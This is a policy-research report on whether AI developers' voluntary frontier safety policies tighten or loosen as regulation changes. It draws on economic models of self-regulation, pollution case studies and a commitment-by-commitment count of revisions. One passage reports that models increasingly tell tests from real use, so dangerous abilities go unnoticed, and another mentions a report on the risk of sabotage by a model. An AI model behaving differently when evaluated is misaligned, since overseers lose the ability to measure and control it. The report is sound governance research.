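# Do AI companies' voluntary safety policies tighten or loosen as regulatory pressure changes?

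## What the safety policies promise and what counts as regulatory pressure

A frontier safety policy sets out how an AI developer tests its most capable models for catastrophic risk and what it will do with the results. Anthropic calls its policy a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, and eleven other developers have followed.

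The companies wrote these policies voluntarily and can rewrite them. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected every public version and found that seven of the twelve developers had revised their policies at least once, nineteen times in all. Some of those revisions came around the time a law passed, was vetoed or took effect. This timing raises the question of whether companies tighten their promises when regulation looks likely and loosen them when it looks less likely, or revise them for other reasons.

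### One commitment, from test to pause

Most of these policies rest on if-then commitments. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the general form: if a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place and will delay release or further development until it does. X is the capability threshold, the level of a dangerous ability at which the policy requires stronger safeguards. For example, X could be the ability to talk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction.

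Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the American biosafety levels for handling dangerous pathogens. It placed Claude 2, Anthropic's model at the time, at ASL-2, meaning that the model showed early signs of dangerous abilities but did not yet pose a risk of catastrophe. Anthropic defined a catastrophe as harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

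A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of deliberate catastrophic misuse, compared with what search engines and textbooks already allow. It would also reach ASL-3 if it succeeded half the time on tasks that tested for early signs of an ability to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic counted abilities that someone could bring out for less than 1% of the original training cost, because a thief could do the same with a stolen model.

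Anthropic promised to test for these abilities every three months, and also each time a model's "effective compute" had grown fourfold. Effective compute is roughly the computing power that training would have taken without improvements in method. The tests were meant to trigger a warning at about one-sixth of the effective compute of the level that worried the company. A model that narrowly avoided the warning at one test could grow at most fourfold before the next, so the next test should still catch it before it reached that level.

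Before training an ASL-3 model, Anthropic needed security strong enough that criminals and terrorist groups would be unlikely to steal the model's weights, the numerical parameters that make it up. It could then deploy the model only if world-class experts attacked its safeguards and failed to extract seriously dangerous help.

Under its 2023 policy, if a model triggered the tests before the security measures were ready, Anthropic would stop training and check for a false alarm. If the alarm was false, it would design new tests and amend the policy before continuing. If it was real, training would not resume until Anthropic had defined the next safety level in writing and put its security measures in place. If the model had already passed the level, the company would lock down the weights immediately, and senior staff would decide whether to delete them. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability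 Scaling* called the promise to pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy. Anthropic has since replaced the 2023 policy, including the pause commitment, most thoroughly in a February 2026 rewrite.

Even the first version of Anthropic's policy allowed some loosening. Anthropic reserved the right to relax its restrictions substantially in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent, but only in consultation with governments. It also stated that the existence of equally dangerous models at other companies would not make its own acceptable.

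An if-then commitment requires little of a company at first, but much more once models approach the capability threshold. The Carnegie primer counts the light initial burden as a merit, since people who think the dangerous capability is far off can accept the commitment and expect it to require little more than a programme of tests. The later burden complicates the rest of this report's analysis. A company may want to change an old commitment because it has become much harder to keep, even in a year when no legislature has acted.

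### Who makes these promises and who can change them

Most of the policies originate in an agreement at the AI Seoul Summit. On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, agreeing to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each company was to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" (AGORA, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). It was not to develop or deploy a model that safeguards could not keep below those thresholds. The companies would choose the thresholds themselves, with input from governments and others.

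Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had policies by then, though Google DeepMind's was only four days old. Naver and Magic published theirs that summer. The other seven (Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA and xAI) published theirs in February 2025, as the deadline fell. Six of the original signatories are not among the twelve: IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai.

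The Seoul signatories also agreed that their approaches "may evolve in the future", provided that they publicly explain any change and give their reasons. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve policies by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found some provision for updates in all of them. Only nine had capability thresholds, and only eight stated conditions for halting development.

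In every case that METR quotes, the company itself decides whether to revise its policy, and nobody outside it holds a veto. At Anthropic, under the version then in force, the chief executive and a designated safety officer propose changes and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees with a say in choosing the board. At OpenAI, an internal safety group reviews changes and advises company leadership, which decides. At Microsoft, the Chief Responsible AI Officer reviews changes. Magic requires board approval with input from outside advisers, which is about the most outside involvement that any of these companies provides for.

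### Why "stricter" and "looser" are hard to read off

These documents contain dozens of commitments, and a revision rarely changes them all in the same direction. For example, a company can widen the list of risks it tests for and, in the same revision, change a "must" to a "may". Zhu counts a change as material if it alters what a commitment requires in at least one of six respects: its scope, its threshold or trigger, who must act, how binding the wording is, what they must disclose, and what happens after a bad result.

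By Zhu's coding, Meta's April 2026 revision added 57 commitments, strengthened 13, and weakened, removed or relocated 11. On a simple count, the policy became much stricter. But one of the weakened commitments covered models that reach the "high" risk threshold, and there Meta replaced "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations". A reader concerned mainly with whether dangerous models are released could reasonably give that change more weight than many of the additions. A single commitment can also become stricter in some respects and looser in others, as happened in 54 of the 306 changes to existing commitments in Zhu's data. Whether a policy tightened or loosened overall therefore depends partly on how the reader weighs its parts, so it is safer to ask which commitments changed and in which direction.

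### Regulatory pressure

Regulatory pressure is the cost that a company expects from outside rules, calculated as the probability that the rules will bind it multiplied by the cost of complying. Stricter rules are often less likely to take effect, so weakening a bill can increase the pressure. Suppose a company gives a bill a 10% chance of becoming law and thinks compliance would cost $100 million. The pressure is $10 million. If legislators then weaken the bill so that compliance would cost only $20 million, and its chance of becoming law rises to 80%, the pressure rises to $16 million, even though newspaper readers would probably see the change as a win for the industry.

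The probability in this formula is the company's own estimate, which outsiders almost never see. They have to guess it from bills, votes, vetoes and elections. A veto doesn't always reduce the probability to zero, because another bill may follow.

Regulatory pressure also varies by government and by company at any one time. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes that Executive Order 14179 revoked earlier presidential orders that had established federal AI safety requirements. That order, issued in January 2025, lowered federal pressure. Later that year, California adopted a law that requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, and the European Union completed a code of practice with its own duties. New York also has rules. One government may pass a law in the same month that another delays or repeals one. Adding the pressures together does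 not work well either, because the duties overlap and a company can do some of the work once for several governments. A Californian or EU rule also need not affect Naver in South Korea or G42 in the United Arab Emirates as much as it affects Anthropic.

The word "preemption" is used for two things that can have opposite effects on a safety policy. Economists use it for a company or industry restraining itself voluntarily so that legislators see no need for a law, while lawyers use it for a national rule that overrides state laws. The first is better called forestalling and the second federal preemption. A company that hopes to forestall a California law has a reason to tighten its policy. If it comes to believe that Congress will override California anyway, it loses much of that reason, unless the national rule would also be demanding.

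### Five explanations for a revision

A company may change its safety policy because new tests show its models to be more or less dangerous than it had thought. It may be responding to the threat of regulation, tightening its policy to make a law look unnecessary and loosening it when a law looks unlikely. Competition may drive the change, since a developer that delays a model for safety falls behind one that does not; *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* describes how one laboratory's weaker standards give the others a market incentive to follow. The company may have learned from experience that some of its promises were unclear, unworkable or badly aimed. Or it may be limiting its legal exposure, because breaking a promise that was once only embarrassing to break can bring penalties after a law makes it enforceable.

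Several of these can operate at once. The threat of rules and legal exposure are the easiest to confuse because both concern the law, yet they can have opposite effects. A company has reason to promise more when a law might pass, but it may have reason to promise less once a law has passed that holds it to whatever it has published.

### Text, practice and risk

All of this concerns the text of the policies, which outsiders can read, but a company's internal practice can be stricter or looser than the text. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the web page where the company logs revisions, includes the findings of its October 2024 review of its first year under the policy. The company had finished its latest round of tests three days late, had run some tests without certain basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and in one domain had not designed the tests to establish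 the sixfold safety margin. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It also lengthened the testing interval from three months to six, arguing that rushing made the tests worse. The text was therefore loosened partly because practice had already fallen short of it.

In February 2026, Anthropic did more than its policy required. The policy called for a written case on the risks of misaligned goals once a model crossed a threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway because it found that judgement increasingly hard to make with confidence. This extra step would not show up in a comparison of policy versions.

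*International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites research that found companies were inconsistent in keeping their earlier voluntary commitments, doing best on measures such as watermarking AI-generated content and worst on securing model weights.

Risk can change even when a policy's text and a company's practice do not. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, report that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards after testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. A company can find itself in this position without having changed its policy. Bengio and colleagues also found that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, which makes dangerous abilities easier to miss. A developer could therefore follow its policy fully and still not know that a model had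 crossed a threshold.

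## What economic models predict, and how the predictions fared in other industries

Economists studied why companies restrain themselves long before any AI developer had a safety policy, and most of their evidence concerns pollution. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998; published in the *Journal of Law and Economics* in 2000) contains the model of forestalling, or self-regulation meant to head off legal restrictions, that best fits this report's question. The model was built with cases like this one in mind: in 1995, six Wall Street firms agreed to tighten their controls on derivatives trading, hoping to head off such restrictions.

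### When restraint pays

The model is a game in three stages. First, the companies choose how much pollution to cut voluntarily, which may be none. Second, consumers, who dislike both pollution and high prices, see this choice and decide whether to organise for a law. Organising has a fixed cost, because people have to find out what the pollution does to them, work out which law would help and agree on a common position. If they organise, they and the companies lobby against each other, and the result determines how much more the companies must cut. Finally, the companies compete in the market, bearing the cost of both the voluntary and compulsory cuts.

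Maxwell and colleagues solve the game by working backwards from its last stage. The companies can foresee how much a political fight would cost and what law would result, so they know how much voluntary restraint would leave consumers indifferent between organising and not organising. Consumers will accept less restraint than the law would require because they get it without having to campaign, which makes it profitable for companies to forestall the law.

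How much restraint the companies choose depends on what it costs consumers to organise. If the cost is very high, consumers would not organise even against companies that did nothing, so the companies do nothing. As the cost falls, the companies have to offer more restraint to keep consumers from organising. At some point that restraint may cost more than a lobbying fight, and the companies then offer none. In some versions of the model this never happens, because lobbying is so expensive for consumers that the companies do better to keep them from organising even when organising is free.

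An invented example with one company illustrates all of this. A proposed law would require 10 units of restraint, each costing the company 1. If campaigners push for the law, it passes with probability 0.5, and opposing it costs the company 2. A company that promises nothing and fights the law therefore expects to pay 0.5 × 10 + 2 = 7. Campaigners value each unit of restraint at 1. If the company has already restrained itself by v units, campaigners expect to gain 0.5 × (10 − v) from pushing for the law. They campaign if this exceeds their organising cost, F.

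| Organising cost (F) | Restraint that keeps campaigners at home | What the company does |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | Nothing, since nobody would campaign anyway |
| 4 | 2 | Restrains itself by 2 |
| 2 | 6 | Restrains itself by 6 |
| 1 | 8 | Nothing, since 8 is more than the expected 7 from fighting |

Restraint peaks at 7 units, when F is 1.5, and drops to zero as F falls further. A partial promise would leave the company worse off than promising nothing: at F = 1, if it promised 4 units, it would still face the campaign and expect to pay 4 + 0.5 × 6 + 2 = 9. The threat of a law grows as F falls from 2 to 1, but an outsider who saw the company abandon its promises over that range might well conclude that the threat had receded.

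The company also promises more when an effective law is more likely. If F stays at 2 but the company and the campaigners come to expect Congress to override state laws, the chance of an effective law might fall from 0.5 to 0.1. A campaign could then gain at most 1, which is less than it costs, so the company's best promise would fall from 6 units to none. If the chance rose to 0.8 instead, the company would promise 7.5 units.

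Voluntary restraint that forestalls a law need not harm the public. Maxwell and colleagues show that, provided neither side's lobbying much alters the effectiveness of the other's, consumers are better off when companies forestall a law this way than when consumers fight for one against companies that have done nothing. Consumers sometimes get somewhat less restraint than the law would have imposed, but they avoid the cost of lobbying for it. Government subsidies for campaigners can therefore harm them, if organising becomes so cheap that companies give up on voluntary restraint and wait for the law.

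### Promises that a company can take back

The model assumes that voluntary restraint is binding, which fits AI badly. For example, a company builds cleaner technology into its plant, or sells an environmental group the right to dictate how it logs a forest. If restraint isn't binding, Maxwell and colleagues note, it has "no commitment value and thus no strategic effect". An AI developer can rewrite its policy, so campaigners may expect it to withdraw its 6 units as soon as the bill fails. If they do, they have no reason to let the bill fail.

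Taken literally, the model rules out loosening, because a company that has rebuilt its plant will not rebuild it again when a bill fails. Loosening after a veto makes sense only if the company can take its promise back, and such a promise can forestall a law only if campaigners can try again. If they can revive the bill every year, the company has a reason to keep its promise while a revival looks likely and to drop it once it doesn't. The idea that AI policies tighten and loosen with regulatory pressure therefore extends the economic model, and evidence for the model from factories with new equipment only partly supports that idea.

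### Free riding

Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, points out that the consequences of failing to self-regulate often fall on the whole industry, so each company is tempted to leave the effort to its rivals.

The invented example can show when companies give in to this temptation. Suppose the company is split into four equal ones, which share the cost of fighting equally, and the law would require each to supply a quarter of any missing restraint. At F = 2, they must promise 6 units in total, or 1.5 each, to prevent the campaign. This is better for the group than promising nothing and fighting, which has an expected cost of 1.75 per company. But if one company promises nothing while the other three keep to 1.5, the total is 4.5 and the campaign goes ahead. The law would then require another 5.5 units, or about 1.4 from each company.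 With an even chance of passage and a quarter of the cost of the fight, the defector's expected cost is about 1.2. Since this is less than 1.5, the company defects and the arrangement collapses.

At F = 4 the companies need only 2 units in total, or 0.5 each. A company that withheld its share would trigger a fight and lose about 1.6, so each contributes. Maxwell and colleagues prove more generally that companies that cannot coordinate still forestall weak threats, but fail to forestall some that they could have forestalled together. They conclude that competition law should let companies agree on restraint.

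In the model, having more companies in the industry can make forestalling either more or less common, because it worsens free riding but can also change how strict a law the companies would face. Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, modelled an industry that had to meet a joint emissions target or face a tax, and found that a sub-group of companies still had an incentive to take part while the rest rode free. The threat of an AI law could similarly lead a few developers to tighten their policies while others have none.

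### Bargaining with a regulator

Governments often negotiate with companies, using the possibility of a law as leverage. *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli, 1997) found that, with a single company, there is always an agreement that both sides prefer to waiting for the legislature. The company generally agrees to cut more pollution when legislation is more likely. If legislation is likely enough, the agreed cut can reach the level that is best for society, but it may not. With several companies, free riding makes an agreement less likely.

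Fleckinger and Glachant (2010), in *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate*, model a company that can also restrain itself before the talks begin. The regulator gathers evidence and makes the case for a law to the legislature, and more effort makes the law more likely to pass. The regulator stops when further effort would outweigh the expected gain from raising that probability. The law would add a benefit of U(q*) − U(r), where q* is the ideal level of restraint, r is what the company already does voluntarily, and U measures how good each level is for society. The more the company has already done, the less the law would add, so the regulator puts in less effort and the law is less likely to pass.

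The effects of voluntary restraint depend on what the regulator can do. If the regulator can only pursue legislation, voluntary restraint is good for society because the restraint stays in place even if the bill fails. If the regulator can also negotiate an agreement with the company, early restraint weakens the threat of legislation, and the company ends up agreeing to less than it otherwise would have. The company will restrain itself first only if the regulator is a tough negotiator, because it can get a lenient deal from a weak one by waiting.

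Fleckinger and Glachant get the same results when the company lobbies against the bill and when there are several free-riding companies. The results depend on the regulator's effort affecting whether the law passes. If effort affects only how strict the law is, self-regulation makes no difference to social welfare. Under this model, when AI developers tighten their safety policies just before negotiating with a government, the change may not be a net gain for safety, because the government may obtain less in the talks as a result.

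### Two models of AI development

In the pollution models, more pressure on a company usually leads to more restraint, at least up to a point. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) describes a case in which more pressure can lead to less restraint. A developer builds a general-purpose AI model and invests in its safety. A specialist company then adapts the model for a particular use, such as medicine, and makes its own investment in safety. The two companies share the revenue, which in the simplest version of the economic model depends on how safe the final product is.

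In their numerical case, all costs and revenues have a weight of 1. If the two companies share revenue equally and there is no regulation, the developer brings safety to 0.25 and the specialist raises it to 0.5. If a law requires the specialist to reach at least 0.49, the developer can stop investing in safety, because the specialist will have to do all the work to comply. Final safety falls from 0.5 to 0.49, the developer's profit rises from about 0.19 to 0.245, and the specialist's profit falls almost to zero. By the same arithmetic, a weaker floor of 0.38 would lower final safety further, to 0.38. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak floor lowers safety whenever the two companies share revenue, although the proof relies on a particular form of cost curve.

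Floors on both companies can have the opposite effect. In the same example, requiring 0.5 from the developer and 1 from the specialist doubles final safety and raises each company's profit to 0.25. Each company was willing to invest more if it could rely on the other to do the same, and the law makes that possible. This gives a developer a sincere reason to ask for regulation.

In the model, rules that bind the hospitals and banks that use AI, but not developers, could lead developers to loosen their own policies. This happens only where the hospital or bank can make up for what the developer leaves out. A hospital could plausibly filter a chatbot's answers, but it cannot protect a developer's model weights from theft, and that protection is a large part of what frontier safety policies promise.

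*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models two AI developers racing for a large prize. A developer that skips safety precautions moves faster but may lose everything in a disaster. If skipping precautions makes a developer one and a half times as fast, the model predicts that both will take precautions without any prompting when the chance of disaster is above about 78%. Between about 33% and 78%, they skip precautions, although they would be better off collectively if everyone took them. Below 33%, the gain in speed is worth the risk even for the group.

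Penalizing all risk-taking helps in the middle range but does harm in the lowest, and regulators seldom know which range they are in. Han and colleagues therefore let teams choose whether to pledge safe conduct. The pledge takes effect only if the other team pledges too. If a team then breaks its pledge, its rival or an outside institution penalizes it. This gave good results in all three ranges. The scheme needs the penalty because a team could otherwise pledge and then race ahead while its rival stayed cautious. Few AI developers faced such a penalty when they published their first policies.

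### What each explanation predicts

The models show what the five explanations of a policy revision should look like in practice. The predictions for the threat of rules come from the version of the forestalling game in which a company can withdraw its promises, and those for competition come from the race. The predictions for legal exposure also depend on what the law requires and penalises. Suppose a company has promised 12 units of restraint, and a law then requires 10 and penalises anyone who breaks a published promise. The extra 2 units can no longer forestall anything and now carry a legal risk, so the company has a reason to delete them. Under the same law, a company that had promised 7 has to add 3.

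| Explanation | When revisions should come | What should change | Which companies should move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | After tests, incidents or research change the estimate of danger, whatever legislatures are doing | Tighter for dangers that have grown, looser for those that have shrunk | Those whose models have the ability in question |
| Threat of rules | While a bill is pending, and after a veto, an election or a federal override | Tighter as a bill gains ground; looser once it is dead or sure to pass; mainly in matters that the bill covers | Those that the bill would bind, at about the same time |
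| Competition | After a rival releases a strong model or weakens its own policy | Looser, mainly in promises that delay training or release; new clauses that depend on what rivals do | Those that are falling behind, then the others |
| Learning from experience | After a company has worked with its policy for some time | Clearer definitions and different procedures, stricter or looser | Each on its own schedule, and most in early versions |
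| Legal exposure | Between the passage of a law and its first enforcement | Vaguer wording, fewer promises beyond the legal minimum, or a separate compliance document; additions where the law asks for more | Those that the law covers |

Some of these predictions overlap. A company that loosens its policy soon after a law passes may be doing so because it no longer has a law to forestall, or because it fears penalties for breaking its own promises. If it restrained itself only to stop the law, it can now relax its practices to the legal minimum. If it fears penalties, it has a reason to put less in writing but carry on as before. The two motives should therefore lead to different conduct, but outsiders mostly see only the text of the policy.

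The threat explanation is also weak because it can fit almost any outcome. A company may loosen its policy because a law has become too unlikely to worry about or because it has become too likely to prevent. Since the company's estimate of the odds is private, a researcher can pick whichever story fits after the fact. The explanation is testable only if the researcher decides beforehand whether a given event made a law less likely or all but certain. Because companies may loosen in both cases, a study that looked for a straight-line relationship between pressure and strictness could find none even if every company were forestalling regulation exactly as the model describes.

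### Toxic chemicals and the threat of a law

Maxwell and colleagues tested their model on American factories. A 1986 law required manufacturers to report their releases of several hundred toxic chemicals. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began publishing the figures in June 1989, starting with those for 1987. Between 1987 and 1992, releases of seventeen major chemicals fell by 40%. Maxwell and colleagues describe these chemicals as unregulated at the time, so no existing rule explains the fall.

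Maxwell and colleagues compared American states in each of the six years, dividing each state's releases of the seventeen chemicals by the value of goods shipped from the seven industries that produced most of them. Their proxy for the threat of regulation was the number of members of two conservation groups, the Sierra Club and the Natural Resources Defense Council, per thousand residents. A state with more members has more people who want stricter rules and already belong to an organisation that can campaign for them. Pollution may affect how many people join or where they choose to live, so the researchers first predicted membership from other state characteristics, such as education and voting, and used the predicted figure.

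Each additional member per thousand state residents was associated with a 0.018 drop in releases relative to shipments, about 5% of the average. The average state had 2.2 members per thousand. But releases also fell by 0.033 a year, about 9% of the average, after controlling for membership and the other variables. Most of the 40% fall therefore came from a trend common to all states, which differences in membership between them cannot explain.

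Maxwell and colleagues suspect that publishing the figures caused part of the trend, because campaigners no longer had to collect the information themselves, which in the model is a fall in F. Montana was the only state where releases relative to shipments did not fall, and they suggest that organising there remained too difficult after one copper company's long domination of the state. Their explanation is plausible, but they had no figures from before 1987 to test it, and cleaner technology could have produced a similar trend.

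Membership of conservation groups is also an imperfect measure of the threat of legislation. Places with many environmentalists have customers, employees and local journalists who care about pollution, and a company might clean up to satisfy them even if it saw no chance of a law. Investors also responded to pollution. Maxwell and colleagues cite one study that found companies reporting releases lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value on the day the first figures came out, and another that found the companies with the largest losses later cut their emissions more than their peers. Fear of lawsuits or lost sales would explain these findings as well as fear of regulation would.

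A voluntary federal programme provides a second comparison. In February 1991 the EPA asked companies to cut the same seventeen chemicals by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995, with no penalty for refusing. From 1991 to 1994 releases of the seventeen fell by 42%, and those of the other reported chemicals by 22%. Maxwell and colleagues think the programme may have signalled that rules for these chemicals would follow. The official terms did not suggest this. Innes and Sam (2008) quote a description of the programme as "enforcement neutral", meaning that companies would face no special scrutiny for staying out and get no relief for joining. Companies could still have expected a law if the voluntary targets failed. But releases of the seventeen may also have fallen faster because the EPA had picked chemicals that were easier to cut.

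Overall, the American data support the model's prediction that a stronger threat brings more restraint. They provide little evidence for or against its prediction that restraint collapses because a law has become easy to get. Maxwell and colleagues raise that collapse only as a possibility for states with very strong conservation lobbies, such as California.

### Promises without penalties

Researchers can also use the toxic-release figures to test whether companies that publicly promise restraint then practise it. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main American trade body, launched a programme called Responsible Care in October 1989, when its members had a poor reputation. An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people in 1984, and favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14% over the 1980s. Nash observes that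 trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that citizens and government consider unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control.

Members of the association had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes required them to set up programmes and appoint specialists, but let them choose their own targets. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, with no requirement for outside verification. The association had not expelled anyone for falling short, and a member of its board called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The early frontier safety policies resemble this design in that the companies choose their own thresholds and mostly judge for themselves whether a model has reached them.

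In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox followed 3,606 chemical facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and branch of the industry. About 130 of the companies belonged to the programme in 1990, and 160 by 1996.

Large companies, well-known companies, and companies that polluted more than similar ones were more likely to be members of Responsible Care. In the main comparison, members improved more slowly than non-members, by 0.045 a year on a scale where the typical spread is about 0.4. The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each company with itself before and after joining or leaving. However, few companies joined or left after 1990, so this second test relied on little data. The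 study is therefore good evidence that Responsible Care did not speed up its members' improvement, and weaker evidence that it slowed them down.

The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the decade. Members made large reductions, but they did not improve faster after 1990 than they had before, while non-members did. Someone who looked only at members might therefore have credited the programme for their reductions. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn outsiders' attention to the companies that had not joined. If so, membership gave companies some protection from pressure even if they did nothing to earn it.

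Self-regulation had more encouraging results in nuclear power. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American plant operators inspected each other through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. King and Lenox report that Joseph Rees, in a detailed study, judged the arrangement highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. The industry had few companies, little economic competition, and a government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The institute twice gave the commission its assessment of a plant, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown.

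In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King later named outside coercion and impartial evaluation among the features of programmes that work. The coercion can come from campaigning organisations or the threat of government regulation. On this view, a threat has to persist after a company makes its promise, which the forestalling model does not require.

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied what makes individual companies keep such promises, using American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had committed themselves without an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to follow through.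 Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace conventional enforcement.

In these findings, two forms of regulatory pressure were associated with opposite outcomes. Companies under close inspection were more likely to keep their promises, while those explicitly threatened when they made their promises were more likely to break them. If this carries over to AI, a policy that a developer tightens to stop a bill may be stricter on paper than one it adopts unprompted, but the developer may follow it less faithfully.

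The forestalling model also assumes that voluntary restraint weakens the demand for a law. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2019), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested this in experiments on voters, activists and government officials. Relatively modest voluntary programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek stricter environmental regulation, and the effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined. A company therefore has some reason to expect forestalling to work, and to want its rivals to take part. However, the experiments measured what people said they would support, not whether legislatures passed laws.

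### Measured pollution and unmeasured risk

All the studies of chemical plants rely on figures that have no counterpart in AI. Factories report their releases in pounds, so King and Lenox could track 246 chemicals over ten years and weight them using thresholds the government had already set for accidental spills, from one pound for the most dangerous substances to 5,000 for relatively benign ones. They could also account for each plant's size and products. Even so, their models explained only a small part of the variation in how fast companies improved. King and Lenox describe the chemical industry as one of the most closely measured, in a country with elaborate reporting rules, and say a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many other industries.

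Frontier AI developers publish test results, but they choose many of the tests themselves and change them from one model to the next. There is also no agreed unit for adding the danger of a stolen model to the danger of one that helps someone build a weapon. Outsiders can therefore compare mainly the text of the policies across companies and years. That comparison would have been badly misleading in the chemical industry. Some 130 companies adopted the same demanding codes in 1990, but a researcher who read only the documents could not have known that the companies' emissions were improving no faster than before.

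AI safety policies are also meant to prevent a rarer kind of harm. Toxic releases happen every day, so a company that neglects its promises soon has worse figures to report. But a careless AI developer might never cause a catastrophe, even if a careful one does. King and Lenox left chemical accidents out of their measure of performance because accidents are too rare to show much about how well a company is doing.

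## Comparing successive versions of the policies

Comparing two versions side by side is the most direct way to find out whether a policy has tightened or loosened. Zhu collected 43 files from the twelve developers, along with any explanations the companies had published for their changes, and traced twelve of the nineteen revisions commitment by commitment. Five of the other seven were Anthropic revisions for which the company had published a redline, a marked-up copy that shows every edit. The remaining two, one by Anthropic and one by Google DeepMind, are missing from the results.

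### One threshold, step by step

Zhu counted any sentence in which a company binds itself to a practice as a commitment, whether it uses "must" or only "may". For each commitment in the old version, Zhu looked for the passage in the new one that covers the same matter, then coded the commitment as retained, strengthened, weakened, removed or relocated. A relocated commitment survives only in a companion document or a list of recommendations. Zhu coded commitments in the new version as added if they had no counterpart in the old one. If a commitment became stricter in one respect and looser in another, Zhu coded it as weakened.

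Google DeepMind changed its threshold for models that speed up AI research during 2025. In version 2.0, from February, a model reached the threshold if it "can or has been used" to accelerate AI development, with progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". In version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), published that September, a model reaches it if it "has been used" this way, with progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates". Zhu treated this as one changed commitment because the two passages cover the same matter, and coded it as weakened because the company had removed the number.

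That decision is open to argument. Under Zhu's rules, anything introduced by "e.g." is an illustration, and dropping an illustration does not normally count as a material change. But "2x" was the only multiple in the definition, and two other edits to the same sentence also loosen it. Google DeepMind deleted "can", which changed the test from what a model is able to do to what someone has already done with it, and that may come later. The phrase "historical rates" also has no fixed end date. If progress in 2025 ran at one and a half times the 2020–2024 rate, a model that sped it up by another third would double the older rate, but the acceleration measured from 2025 would be only a third.

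The last step is to check what the company told its readers. Google DeepMind (2025) wrote in its blog post announcing version 3.0 that it had "sharpened" the definitions of its capability levels. Someone who read only the post would know that the definitions had changed, but would probably expect them to be more precise, so Zhu coded the change as partially announced. It counts as identified on a lenient reading, which requires only that the company point to the right group of commitments, but not on a strict reading, which requires the company to convey the direction of the change.

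### Which way the changes went

Zhu found 306 material changes to existing commitments. Of these, 230 (75%) were loosenings, in which the company weakened, removed or relocated the commitment, and 76 were tightenings. Another 231 commitments carried over without material change. The share of loosenings stays between 67% and 78% when any one company is left out. It falls only to 70% when the analysis excludes changes that both loosened and tightened a commitment, which Zhu counted as loosenings.

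However, the companies also added 173 new commitments, by Zhu's count. Together, the tightenings and additions total 249, slightly more than the loosenings.

| Company | Loosened | Tightened | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 103 | 14 | 48 |
| OpenAI | 30 | 2 | 10 |
| Google DeepMind | 23 | 16 | 19 |
| Meta | 11 | 13 | 57 |
| Microsoft | 9 | 4 | 8 |
| Naver | 11 | 4 | 9 |
| xAI | 43 | 23 | 22 |
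| Total | 230 | 76 | 173 |

Tightenings and additions outnumber loosenings overall only because of Meta's single revision. Without it, loosenings lead by 219 to 179. Yet tightenings and additions are ahead at five of the seven companies, though only narrowly at Microsoft, Naver and xAI. Naver's count of additions is probably too high, because Zhu had only a summary page in English for its first version. Loosenings are not outnumbered at Anthropic and OpenAI, which published the two oldest policies, both in 2023. These two companies had the longest to discover which of their promises were hard to keep, and their models have been among the most capable, so their thresholds were more likely to start constraining them.

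Neither the 75% nor the surplus is a fair summary by itself. The 75% excludes new promises, so it understates how much a company has tightened its policy if it did so mainly by adding to it. The surplus overstates tightening because it counts a new sentence about what a company "may" do as a full addition. Replacing one safeguard with another can also count as both a removal and an addition.

Counting changes also treats minor and major ones alike. For example, the following changes by Microsoft and Anthropic would each count as one loosening. Microsoft used to promise to discuss how to improve its framework every six months, and now promises to do so at least every twelve. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic promised to pause training if a new model matched one that needed stricter security and the security was not ready. In version 3.0, it promises to delay development only while it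 believes that it has a significant lead over its competitors.

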